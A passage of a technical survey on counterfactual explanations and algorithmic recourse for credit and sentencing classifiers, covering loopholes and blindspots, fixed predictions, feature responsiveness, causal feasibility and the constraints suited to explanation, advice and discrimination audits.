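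Fixed denials can also leave a classifier's mistakes undetected. A lender learns whether people repay only if it approves them, so it would never find out if the classifier was wrong about those 15 people.

### Loopholes and blindspots

Methods that search for recourse can fail in two ways. A loophole is a recommended action that breaks a constraint, such as one that adds two years to a person's account history but only one year to their age. A blindspot occurs when a method returns no action for someone who has recourse.

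Kothari and colleagues measured both on three credit data sets, using complete reachable sets as the standard. They tested DiCE and the integer program of Ustun, Spangher and Liu, which works only for linear classifiers. Both methods can enforce limits on single features but not limits that link several features. The percentages are shares of the people each classifier denied.

| Data set | Classifier | No recourse | Integer program: loopholes | Integer program: blindspots | DiCE: loopholes | DiCE: blindspots |
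|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.1% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| FICO | XGBoost | 22.3% | – | – | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| FICO | random forest | 31.3% | – | – | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German credit | logistic regression | 7.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 7.1% | – | – | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| German credit | random forest | 28.6% | – | – | 24.0% | 3.4% |
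| Give Me Some Credit | logistic regression | 15.6% | 40.7% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5% | – | – | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | random forest | 0.2% | – | – | 57.7% | 2.3% |

Loopholes are more dangerous than blindspots because the advice looks usable. Some are easy to miss. In the FICO data, for example, going from "late payment within the last five years" to "none" takes time, so the length of the account history must also increase. A blindspot is visible because the method returns nothing, but the user cannot tell whether the search failed or no recourse exists. DiCE returned nothing for 42.7% of the people whom XGBoost denied on the FICO data, and about half of them had recourse.

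Kothari and colleagues also gave the two methods different sets of constraints for the logistic regression on the FICO data. They judged all the results against the full set of constraints.

| Constraints given to the method | Integer program: returned an action | Integer program: loopholes | DiCE: returned an action | DiCE: loopholes | DiCE: blindspots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features and permitted values | 99.9% | 95.5% | 65.6% | 50.3% | 14.6% |
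| The same, plus one-way changes | 85.9% | 41.1% | 57.0% | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| The same, plus links between features | 85.9% | 41.1% | 57.6% | 34.4% | 21.0% |

With the simplest constraints, the integer program seemed to find recourse for nearly everyone, but almost all of the actions it proposed were impossible. Adding constraints that let some features change in only one direction helped a great deal. Adding constraints that link features to one another made no real difference because neither method could enforce them.

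The integer program failed to find possible actions for many people who had recourse, even though its blindspot rate was zero. Of the people denied, 77.8% had recourse, but only 85.9 − 41.1 = 44.8% got a possible recommendation. Another 33% had recourse but got an impossible recommendation, which counts as a loophole and not as a blindspot.

The results also give lenders a reason to check for fixed predictions before choosing a classifier. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, but 31.3% of the people denied under the random forest had no recourse, nine percentage points more than under XGBoost.

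### Feature responsiveness scores

A list of reachable records can also reveal which single features are worth changing. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, define the score of feature j as the share of possible actions on that feature alone that lead to the desired label:

μⱼ(x) = (number of approved records in Rⱼ(x)) / (number of records in Rⱼ(x))

Rⱼ(x) contains the records that the person can reach by changing feature j, including any further changes that follow from it. It excludes the original record. If a feature cannot change, its score is 0.

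In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor asks for credit. The bank would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

Bertossi and colleagues' COUNTER score is similar, but it draws from all of a feature's values, including the current one. If zero to three loans are equally likely, the number of loans has a COUNTER score of 2/4 = 1/2. Age could also have a positive COUNTER score if older applicants get approved, which would be informative about the classifier but useless to the applicant.

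American lenders must give people the main reasons for denying them credit, and the consumer finance regulator recommends listing up to four. According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders typically pick these reasons with SHAP or LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs near the person's record. For the logistic regression on the FICO data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could reverse the decision if changed alone. Removing features that nobody can change lowered the SHAP figure only to 70.3%.

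Part of this failure was unavoidable. Only 41.0% of the people denied could reverse the decision by changing one feature. Another 36.8% had to change several features together, and 22.2% could not reverse it through any change open to them. SHAP could have listed a useful feature for at most 41.0% of people, and it did so for 22.7%. Responsiveness scores identify a useful feature for all 41.0%, but the rest need a different kind of notice.

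A notice that names a responsive feature can still mislead an applicant if it omits the value that feature must reach. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with continuous features, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The classifier would have approved them at 66%, denied them at 55%, and approved them at anything below 50.4%. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could get approved by changing income alone only if it fell by at least $581.

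The share of fixed predictions can vary widely even between classifiers of the same type. Cheon and colleagues report that XGBoost left 53.1% of the people it denied on the FICO data without recourse, while Kothari and colleagues report 22.3%. The two teams report the same figures for logistic regression and random forests, so the most likely explanation is that they trained different XGBoost classifiers.

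### Confined regions

Checking the people in a data set can miss fixed predictions for people who apply later. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore search for whole regions of the product space. A region is confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction and responsive if everyone in it has recourse, though many regions are neither.

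The ReVer method works with linear classifiers and searches for boxes, which are regions defined by a lower and an upper bound on each feature. A box is confined if no person in it has a permitted action that leads to approval. To prove this, the solver searches for a combination of the constraints that gives a contradiction. Suppose approval requires at least 2 points, savings can add at most 1, and people in a certain age group get no points from anything else. If s is the number of points from savings, the constraints are s ≤ 1 and −s ≤ −2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so nobody in that age group can get approval. ReVer searches for the largest box that has such a proof.

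Lawless and colleagues tested regions defined by combinations of fixed features, such as age and gender. On the FICO data, ReVer certified 54.2% of 155 regions as responsive. A simpler audit, which checked only the training records in each region, classified 91.6% as responsive, so it was wrong about 37.4% of all regions. Checking 100 random records per region reduced the error rate to 12.3%. ReVer took less than five seconds on average.

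A box is also easy to read, and finding one requires no data about individuals. Lawless and colleagues used ReVer to audit a public scoring system that Pennsylvania developed for criminal sentencing. The system has 37 features and rates people who score under 5 points as low-risk. The audit held age and gender fixed and let everything in a person's criminal history change, subject to logical rules. It found two confined regions, both defined by age and gender. According to *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), one consequence is that the system predicts reoffending for every male defendant under 21, whatever his criminal history. Earlier outside audits had missed this.

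Two confined regions are easy to summarize, but other classifiers have many more. In tests by Lawless and colleagues, ReVer found at least 100 in each of the three data sets. Each additional region it finds raises the proven minimum share of possible records with fixed predictions, though the true share may be higher.

### Continuous features

No method can list every reachable record if a feature is continuous, so Kothari and colleagues divided such features into buckets before training. If a feature is left continuous, their solver can test whether a proposed record is reachable, but it cannot prove that every reachable record would lead to a denial.

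For small steps, *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) represents the constraints as a cone of directions that the fixed and one-way features permit, and has the person follow the steepest of these.

Suppose a classifier's score rises by 3 per unit of savings and by 4 per unit of age, and the applicant is 15 points short. If both features could change freely, the steepest slope would be √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the estimated distance to approval would be 15/5 = 3. With age fixed, the slope is 3 and the estimated distance is 5, so an applicant who can change savings by at most 4 units cannot reach approval. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* proves that constraints of this kind can never shorten the estimated distance.

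Cheon, Stewart and colleagues replace the full list with a random sample of reachable records. If the classifier denies all n sampled records, an auditor can conclude that it would approve less than a share τ of the reachable records, with at most a probability α of being wrong, as long as

n > log α / log(1 − τ)

With α = 0.05, 29 records are enough for τ = 0.1, and 299 for τ = 0.01. Finding no approvals in the sample does not prove that recourse is absent. If one reachable record in 1,000 leads to approval, a sample of 299 misses all such records about 74% of the time. An applicant needs only one such record, provided that someone can find it and tell them about it.

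The researchers applied the test to a classifier that predicts whether people leaving prison in New York State will be rearrested. They assumed that people could clear their criminal history and join more programs, but could not change their demographic features. The test flagged 5,084 people as having fixed predictions. (The paper gives this as 17.3% of those predicted to be rearrested, but 5,084 is 17.3% of all 29,400 people in the data.) By lifting one constraint at a time, the researchers found that most of these predictions depended on age at release and a record of drug abuse.

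### Personal constraints

Inherent constraints leave out everything particular to one person. A parent may be unable to work more hours, and someone else may have no one to act as guarantor. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend audits with inherent constraints for exposing harmful classifiers, but not for certifying classifiers as safe.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, distinguish two kinds of personal constraint. Hard constraints specify which features a person cannot change at all. Soft constraints describe how difficult the remaining changes are, for example when someone can easily raise their income by up to 10% but would struggle to increase their savings. Soft constraints enter the search as weights in the cost:

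cost = Σᵢ wᵢ · costᵢ

The sum runs over the features that the person can change, and a larger wᵢ discourages changes to feature i. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023) also minimizes a sum of personal costs over the actionable features.

Budde and colleagues consider three ways to ask people for this information before the search, each more demanding than the last. People can sort features into those they can and cannot change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. Most earlier studies instead asked for feedback on finished recommendations. People then don't have to judge features in the abstract, but they may be unable to follow the first recommendations.

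Budde and colleagues found that hard constraints can substantially reduce the share of recommendations that work and make the resulting records less plausible. These problems were smaller with soft constraints, but the search still sometimes recommended changing the features that people least wanted to change.

Considering personal constraints can also expose unequal treatment. Suppose two groups of applicants both need to earn £2,000 more, but many people in the second group care for relatives and cannot work longer hours. An auditor who assumes everyone can raise their income would find recourse equally difficult for both groups. Asking people what they can change would reveal that many in the second group have no recourse.

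## Plausibility and causal feasibility

A small change to a record can produce an odd one. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a house that a model values at less than £500,000, but would value above that if it had more bedrooms. The owner could add bedrooms by putting up walls, so the change is coherent and actionable. But houses worth more than £500,000 usually have more floor space too, so few of them resemble the altered house.

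Classifiers also tend to be less reliable where they have little data, as Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues point out in *FACE* (2019). A loan applicant who follows advice to become an unusual kind of customer may therefore get the loan and then default.

### Two models of the population

Plausibility depends on the population, but a data set is only a sample of that population. Bertossi and colleagues consider two ways to model the population from the sample. The product-space model estimates how common each value is and treats the features as independent. If 20% of the people in the sample are children and 50% are married, the model gives married children a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, even if the sample contains none. The empirical model treats the sample as the whole population. It would then give married children a probability of zero, but it also gives a probability of zero to every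 real combination of values missing from the sample.

These zeros make the Resp score useless under the empirical model. To find that a feature matters when c other features change with it, the method needs a record in the sample that differs from the person's in at most c + 1 features. For a person's record drawn at random from the product space, Bertossi and colleagues prove that the chance of finding one is at most

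N · (1 + Σⱼ|Dⱼ|)ᶜ⁺¹ / Πⱼ|Dⱼ|

Here N is the number of records in the sample and |Dⱼ| is the number of values that feature j can take. For the earlier example of 10,000 records with 30 features of ten values each, allowing up to eight accompanying changes gives a bound of

10⁴ × 301⁹ / 10³⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴

or about 2 in 10,000. (The paper prints a tenth of this.) The true chance is far lower, because the formula counts the same set of nine features many times. There are 14,307,150 ways to choose nine features out of 30, and a random record matches a given sample record on the other 21 with probability 10⁻²¹. Multiplying these two numbers by 10,000 gives a bound of about 1.4 in 10 billion. Real customers resemble each other more than random records do, but an explanation with eight accompanying changes would hardly help them anyway.

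Bertossi and colleagues computed Resp with the product-space model but SHAP with the empirical model, because computing SHAP exactly in the product space is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They thus assumed a different population for each score, which may explain part of the disagreement between the scores in the credit and card-fraud experiments.

### Distance and density

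Many measures of plausibility rate an unseen record higher the closer it is to observed ones. The evaluation of PACE, for example, used the average distance to the five nearest training records. These measures depend on the distance formula, so a formula that counts changes of category twice also distorts the measured plausibility.

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) measures a counterfactual's plausibility by its average distance to all sampled records with the desired label, which can hide gaps in the data. Suppose half of all approved applicants have the value 0 for some feature and the other half have 10. Records with the values 0 and 5 are then both at an average distance of 5 from the approved applicants, although none of those applicants has the value 5. A second measure in the paper compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the set of real records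 and would reveal the gap.

The local outlier factor compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbors. A value near 1 is normal, while a value of 4 means the neighbors' surroundings are about four times as dense as the record's. Because the comparison is local, a cluster of equally strange records looks normal. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) calculate the factor among the counterfactuals themselves, so if a method produced similar unrealistic counterfactuals for everyone, they would lie close together and score well.

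### Reconstruction error and class prototypes

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a short code and then tries to restore the record from the code. It works best on records like those in its training data. A large difference between a record x′ and its reconstruction AE(x′) therefore suggests that x′ is unusual:

reconstruction error = ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

A low reconstruction error does not show that the record is typical of the desired label. In one of Van Looveren and Klaise's examples, changing a few pixels made a classifier read an image of a handwritten 5 as a 3, but the autoencoder's reconstruction still looked like a 5. Similarly, the house with extra bedrooms resembles houses in general but not expensive ones.

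Van Looveren and Klaise guide the search for a counterfactual toward a prototype of the other label. Their method encodes records with an autoencoder, finds the K records with that label whose codes are closest to the original's, and averages those codes. Without an autoencoder, it uses a nearby record with the other label. Prototypes also reduce the number of queries. For a black-box classifier of images with 28 × 28 pixels, estimating one gradient takes 1,568 queries, while a step toward the prototype takes only one, to check the label.

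The resulting counterfactuals often change more features. If the K records form separate groups, their average may match no real record. Because the classifier assigns the labels, a prototype of an approved applicant can be based partly on people whom the classifier approved by mistake.

C-CHVAE, the method of *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, searches by changing the original record's code and decoding the result, which should produce records from dense regions. In *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022) object that such a search gives no control over the cost of changing each feature. Its success also depends on how well the network has learned the data. In Markou and colleagues' tests, C-CHVAE had an average local outlier factor of 1.00 on one data set and 34.80 on another.

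### Paths through populated regions

A plausible record may still have no plausible route leading to it. *FACE* describes a method that looks for a route made up of training records:

1. Connect every two records that are within a chosen distance of each other.
2. Give each connection a cost, typically its length times −log p, where p is the estimated density at its midpoint.
3. Keep as possible destinations only the records that have the desired label with enough confidence and lie in a dense enough region.
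4. Find the cheapest route to a destination.

A connection of length 3 across a region of density 0.01 has a weight of 3 × 4.6 = 13.8. Five connections of length 1 through a region of density 0.5 have a total weight of 5 × 0.69 = 3.5, so the longer route has the lower weight. Measuring density only at the midpoint can miss a low-density gap elsewhere along a connection. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) instead defines the weight as an integral of −log p along the whole line.

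Users can also forbid certain steps, such as any that lower a person's age. (The published pseudocode would connect every forbidden pair, evidently by mistake.)

Each record on the route belongs to a different person, so the route shows that people exist at every stage, but not that anyone has moved from one stage to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and handwritten digits, and left the comparison with people's real changes to future work. Large data sets are also a problem because the memory required grows with the square of the number of records. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a fraction of its records for this reason, but leaving out records can remove the intermediate ones that a route needs.

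A counterfactual in a high-density region may still require a change that a person cannot make. On a large set of American survey data, Markou and colleagues found that all of FACE's counterfactuals had the desired label and none were outliers, but only 4.1% obeyed the rule that age cannot decrease, compared with 27.1% for C-CHVAE. FACE can enforce this rule if a user supplies it, so Markou and colleagues probably ran it without the rule.

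### Effects on other features

Changing one feature often changes others, and Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how ignoring this leads to bad advice. In their example, a bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If nothing else changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that

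balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The effect of a raise to $85,000 then follows in three steps:

1. Work out U from the applicant's current record: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance with the same U: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Keeping U fixed makes the result specific to this applicant. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) defines counterfactuals in a causal model this way.

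Advice can also fail when it ignores how changing one feature affects others. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a better rice harvest and learn that a higher field would help. But the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 meters of altitude, and the colder air could cancel the benefit, leaving the predicted harvest unchanged.

Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the listed changes is certain to produce the proposed record only if none of the changed features affects another feature. Otherwise, the person may also have to hold other features constant. For example, the applicant with the raise would have to save none of it, and an ordinary distance measure does not include that effort.

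A person can act directly on some features, while others can change only as a result of something else. A credit score is of the second kind. In a causal model, it could rise after the applicant increased their savings.

In an experiment by Karimi and colleagues with German credit data, the nearest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man was to wait six years. With a causal model of how changing one feature affects others, he could instead wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan from 24 to 22 months. For 50 people, advice that ignored these effects required 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. These figures assume that the causal model is correct. The researchers chose its graph and estimated its equations from the data with linear regression.

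### What the causal model has to get right

The calculation requires a causal graph, which specifies which features affect which, and an equation for each effect. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences two features at once. The loan example shows what happens when these assumptions fail:

| What is really true | Balance after a raise to $85,000 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People save 30% of a raise | $28,000 | $225,000 | approve |
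| People save 20% of a raise | $27,000 | $220,000 | deny |
| A hidden factor, such as thrift, raises both salary and savings, and a raise has no effect on savings | $25,000 | $210,000 | deny |

Advice to earn $100,000 would work in all three cases. Advice that ignores a helpful effect is more demanding than necessary but still works, whereas advice that relies on a nonexistent effect fails. The error may not be detectable from the data, because salary and savings can be correlated in the same way whether one causes the other or a hidden factor causes both.

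*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the true causal equations as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach. In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019), Mahajan, Tan and Sharma require less knowledge by using simple rules where the full equations are unavailable. Their rule about education and age, unlike GeCo's, does not specify how many years more education takes.

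Sometimes a feature is too vaguely defined for a single equation to describe the effects of changing it. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that a person can raise their income through a promotion or by moving to another company. After a promotion, their time in the job keeps growing, while a move resets it to zero, so the same raise could lead to approval in one case and denial in the other. Their method, DEAR, learns from data how other features vary with the one that changes, and needs no causal graph. But differences between people with high and low incomes don't necessarily match what happens to one person after a raise.

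### The order of the changes

If changing one feature affects another, the order of the changes can matter. *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) presents OrdCE, a method that chooses the changes and their order together. It uses a matrix M, whose entries give the effect of a one-unit change in one feature on another. OrdCE measures the effort of each step as the change still needed in that feature after the effects of earlier steps.

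In the OrdCE paper's example, one more unit of job skill raises income by 6. OrdCE recommends improving job skill by 1 and then raising income by 6. Both features change, but the increase in income follows from the improvement in job skill and takes no further effort. A method that ignores how features affect each other would recommend raising income by 5 directly.

Another example requires an increase of 1 in daily working hours, 4 in income and 3 in health. An extra hour of work raises income by 4 and lowers health by 0.5. If all units count equally, the order makes a small difference:

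| Order | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Work, income, health | 1 + 0 + 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Health, work, income | 3 + 1 + 0 | 4 |

OrdCE puts the change in health first because it assumes that later steps do not affect features that have already changed. By the example's numbers, however, the extra hour of work would then reduce the gain in health from 3 to 2.5. Karimi and colleagues distinguish actions that cut a feature off from its usual causes, as a greenhouse does for temperature, from actions that only add to it, as a loan from relatives adds to a bank balance. OrdCE's assumption fits the first kind, but improving health is more like the second.

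Kanamori and colleagues compared OrdCE with a greedy method that first chooses the changes and then orders them. For a neural network on the FICO data, the average effort over all steps was 0.84 with OrdCE and 3.05 with the greedy method under one measure of cost. OrdCE minimizes this effort as part of its objective, so it was likely to do better. The effects between features came from a graph that software had estimated from the data, assuming that all effects are linear.

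### Expert rules and inferred relationships in FCx

Markou and colleagues call a counterfactual "feasible" if it has the desired label, satisfies the expert rules and keeps the variables of the causal model within their domains. In *FACE*, by contrast, the word mainly describes changes that follow a path densely populated with data points. Karimi and colleagues use it for actions that a person can carry out, and call a believable result "plausible".

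FCx trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals and combines two kinds of causal constraint. Experts supply "hard" constraints, such as the rules that age cannot decrease and that more education requires a higher age. The PC algorithm infers "soft" constraints from the data by testing which features remain related once others are taken into account, then building a causal graph from the results. Further penalties discourage outliers and unnecessary changes.

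Markou and colleagues tested FCx on four data sets and trained one version with a rule about a single feature and another with a rule about two. The rules concerned age and education, except for the law school data, where they concerned the entrance exam score and the tier of the school. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that satisfied each rule.

| Data set | One feature: FCx | One feature: Mahajan and colleagues | Two features: FCx | Two features: Mahajan and colleagues |
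|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 74.9% | 65.4% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| KDD census | 94.0% | 90.2% | 90.8% | 74.4% |
| Law school | 93.3% | 88.6% | 94.6% | 75.5% |
| Folktables survey | 91.0% | 81.3% | 84.3% | 68.0% |

All of FCx's counterfactuals had the desired label, and they satisfied the rules more often than the earlier method's in every comparison. But FCx enforces its hard rules only through penalties during training, so the network can still break them. On the Adult data, a quarter of the counterfactuals made the person younger. The paper's abstract describes this as "guaranteeing feasibility", but a guarantee would require a mask, a solver or a final check.

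The soft constraints are also questionable. FCx penalizes any correlation between two features that have no arrow between them in the graph. Yet if age affects both income and marital status, those two features will be correlated even if neither causes the other. For features that do have an arrow between them, the published formula rewards only positive correlations, although many causes lower the values of the features they affect. Leaving out the soft constraints lowered the share of counterfactuals that satisfied the two-feature rule from 82.9% to 80.8% on the Adult data and from 84.3% to 71.2% on the Folktables data. That score depends only on the expert rules, so it does not test whether the inferred graph is correct.

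### Training the classifier for better counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues change the classifier instead of the search for counterfactuals. During training, their method repeatedly generates counterfactuals with gradient descent and compares them with real records that have the desired label. It then adjusts the classifier so that the real records fit the label better and unrealistic counterfactuals fit it worse. It also uses unfinished counterfactuals, which are still close to the original record, to train the classifier to keep the same label after tiny changes.

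The search keeps feature values within permitted ranges and blocks forbidden changes, such as lowering a person's age. The comparison with real records then leaves out differences that the person could not remove. The aim is a classifier that relies less on features such as age, so that people can get approval by changing other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this works for linear classifiers under certain assumptions about the data.

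They compared the method with conventional training on nine data sets. The table shows the four with real tabular data. "Distance to real records" is the average distance to records with the desired label. The last three columns are for searches that could not change age.

| Data set | Distance to real records | Cost of the change | Valid, conventional training | Valid, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
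| Adult census | −0.2% | −4.0% | 99% | 70% |
| California housing | −10.7% | −44.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10.1% | +18.2% | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.7% | −66.0% | 100% | 97% |

Neither change for the Adult data was statistically significant. Across all nine data sets, the distance to real records fell by 15.6% on average and the cost by 18.5%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from applying the second measure to an artificial data set. The cost figures include only valid counterfactuals, so they exclude the 30% of searches on the Adult data that failed after the new training.

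It is also unclear why the required changes shrank most on Give Me Some Credit. The classifier became more sensitive to age on this data set, with a median score of 0.71 compared with 0.16 after conventional training, so less reliance on age cannot explain the reduction. This was also the only data set on which accuracy fell substantially.

The constraints apply to one feature at a time, so they cannot link education to age. Protecting age may also achieve little if the classifier can use another feature instead, such as the length of a person's credit history.

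## Which constraints suit explanation, advice and audit

Holding features such as age fixed helps someone who wants advice they can follow, but it can also hide the reason for a decision. A constraint that suits one purpose may remove the counterfactuals needed for another.

In Bertossi's example, a moving company rejects Mary, an applicant who is six feet tall, weighs 160 pounds and can lift heavy loads. Changing only her recorded gender reverses the decision. That change is useless as advice, but it is the most important fact in the case for an auditor, because the classifier would accept a man with the same record.

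Suppose the company treats gender as fixed in its search, and the classifier would also accept Mary if she weighed 180 pounds. The company could then tell her, "If you had weighed 180 pounds, we would have hired you." The statement is true and coherent, and Mary might be able to act on it, but it gives her no reason to suspect that her gender counted against her.

### The constraints that each purpose needs

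| Constraint | Explaining a decision | Advising the applicant | Auditing for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | yes | yes | yes |
| Actionability | no | yes | no |
| Plausibility | rarely | usually | rarely |
| Causal feasibility | no | yes, if a change has side effects | depends on the type of discrimination |

Advice needs the most constraints because someone has to carry it out. An explanation of a past decision has to identify the values that mattered, whether or not anyone can change them. An audit for discrimination usually concerns gender, race or age, which are the features that actionability constraints hold fixed. (An audit of fixed predictions is different, because it tests whether people have any recourse and therefore needs those constraints.)

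Plausibility constraints can also hinder an audit. Suppose an auditor takes the record of a six-foot man whom the company hired and changes the gender to female. If the company's records contain hardly any women of that height, a plausibility filter would discard the altered record, even though Mary is a six-foot woman.

Coherence is useful for explanation, advice and audit. If an auditor sets the "male" column to 1 without setting the "female" column to 0, the classifier's label might change because both columns are 1 rather than because the gender changed. The auditor might then wrongly accuse the company or miss real discrimination.

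An auditor also learns something when changing a person's gender leaves the label the same, but this does not show that gender played no part. The classifier may deduct points from women and still accept those whose scores stay above the threshold.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Changing only Mary's gender tests whether the classifier uses that feature directly. If the company deletes the gender column, the test no longer works, but the classifier can still treat women worse because of other features.

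In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2024) look for this implicit bias by comparing the counterfactuals of two groups. They train the classifier without the sensitive feature and measure how often each remaining feature appears in each group's explanations. If weight appeared in 70% of the explanations for rejected women and 20% of those for rejected men, the auditor would ask whether the job requires a particular weight. If the search held weight fixed, weight would not appear in any explanation, and the auditor would not see this difference.

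*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) uses a second classifier to predict a missing sensitive feature, such as gender, from the other features. The method generates counterfactuals that would get rejected people accepted and counts how often the predicted gender changes. If it changes for 60 out of 100 rejected women, most of them would need feature values more typical of men to be accepted. The method treats a difference in this rate between men and women as a sign of bias, though the result also depends on how well the second classifier predicts gender.

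A causal model allows a different test. Under counterfactual fairness, which *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) attributes to Kusner and colleagues, a decision must have the same probability after a change in the sensitive feature S from s to s′:

P(Ŷ_{S←s}(U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′}(U) = y | X = x, S = s)

Here Ŷ is the classifier's output, X contains the person's other features, and U stands for unobserved factors that stay the same. The intervention also changes any features that S affects.

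Suppose the company's classifier ignores gender and accepts anyone who can lift heavy loads and weighs at least 170 pounds. Mary weighs 160 pounds, so the classifier still rejects her if only her gender is changed. But if the causal model implies that she would have weighed 185 pounds as a man, the classifier would have accepted her and therefore fails the test. Changing only gender tests whether the classifier uses it directly, while changing weight as well includes gender's effect through weight.

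The second test depends on an accurate causal model, which is hard to build. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) avoids the need for one by matching people from different groups who have similar merits and checking whether their explanations are consistent.

### Testing with impossible inputs

Coherence is a poor constraint for someone who wants to know how the software behaves when something goes wrong. For example, if a fault in the encoder set all the risk-score columns to zero, the rebuilt credit model would treat every applicant as having a score of at least 81.

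A tester can find this fault only by submitting the impossible vector. The same is true of faults triggered by vectors with two 1s or with fractions, which an attacker who could bypass the application form might submit. These tests require access to the encoded columns, and their results describe the software rather than any applicant. The remedy is to reject incoherent vectors before they reach the classifier. All three purposes in the table need coherent vectors because they concern decisions about people.

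Developers may also want to see implausible counterfactuals. If a classifier has learned strange patterns, a method that always returns realistic records can make it look more sensible than it is. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) presents ECCCo, a method that aims to return plausible counterfactuals only if the classifier has learned plausible patterns. For one group of neural networks, even a version of ECCCo that favors plausibility returned very implausible records, which seemed to reflect what the networks had learned.

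### Hidden assumptions in the choice of features

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that choosing which features to mention is much more subjective than it appears. Their criticism also applies to the lists of main reasons that American lenders must provide.

The same change in a feature can result from different actions. For example, an applicant can get a raise through a promotion or a new job. An applicant who doesn't know that length of employment matters could change jobs to earn more and still get rejected. There is also little reason to work hard for six months to get a raise if staying in the same job for those six months would lead to approval anyway.

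The distance formula also affects the advice. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders whose different data lead one to equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and the other with $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get approval from either lender with one more year of employment or $8,000 more income. The first lender would recommend the extra year, because $8,000 counts as 1.6 years. The second would recommend the raise, because it counts as 0.8 years. Neither scale reflects how hard each change would be for this applicant.

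How much a recommended change would burden someone depends on the rest of their life. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance would give up that insurance by staying in the old one to improve a credit application. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices.

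Whoever makes these choices can also steer the explanation. A lender sets the interest rate as well as deciding whether to approve the loan, so it can explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most. A borrower who learns that a higher income would secure a high-interest loan may never find out that paying off debt would secure a cheaper one. Similarly, a search for the easiest changes may conceal that a decision depended largely on race.

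### Several counterfactuals and published constraints

Another option is to give people several counterfactuals and let them choose. Wachter and colleagues considered a diverse set more informative in many situations than the single closest counterfactual. A loan applicant, for example, can then use what they know about their own life without telling the lender. Interactive tools also let people try out changes themselves.

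Barocas and colleagues object that enough counterfactuals could reveal the classifier, which companies want to keep secret. For a linear classifier with 23 numerical features, an applicant might learn exactly how much each feature would have to change on its own to reverse the decision. Those 23 changes give 23 points on the boundary between approval and denial, enough to reconstruct all of it. A few rounded examples reveal much less, but the lender still chooses which ones to show.

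Barocas and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose, at a minimum, how they generate explanations. If the company published its constraints, Mary would know that it had excluded gender from its search, and that gender's absence from her explanation was therefore not evidence that it didn't matter. She still would not know whether it did. To find out, someone would have to run a second search in which gender can change, and people outside the company should be able to run it too.

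To improve the advice, they also propose a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients. This would make it safer for applicants to share private information and harder for a lender to recommend its most profitable loan. They suggest keeping records of how earlier applicants won approval, which would show which advice people can follow.

### Advice after a change of model

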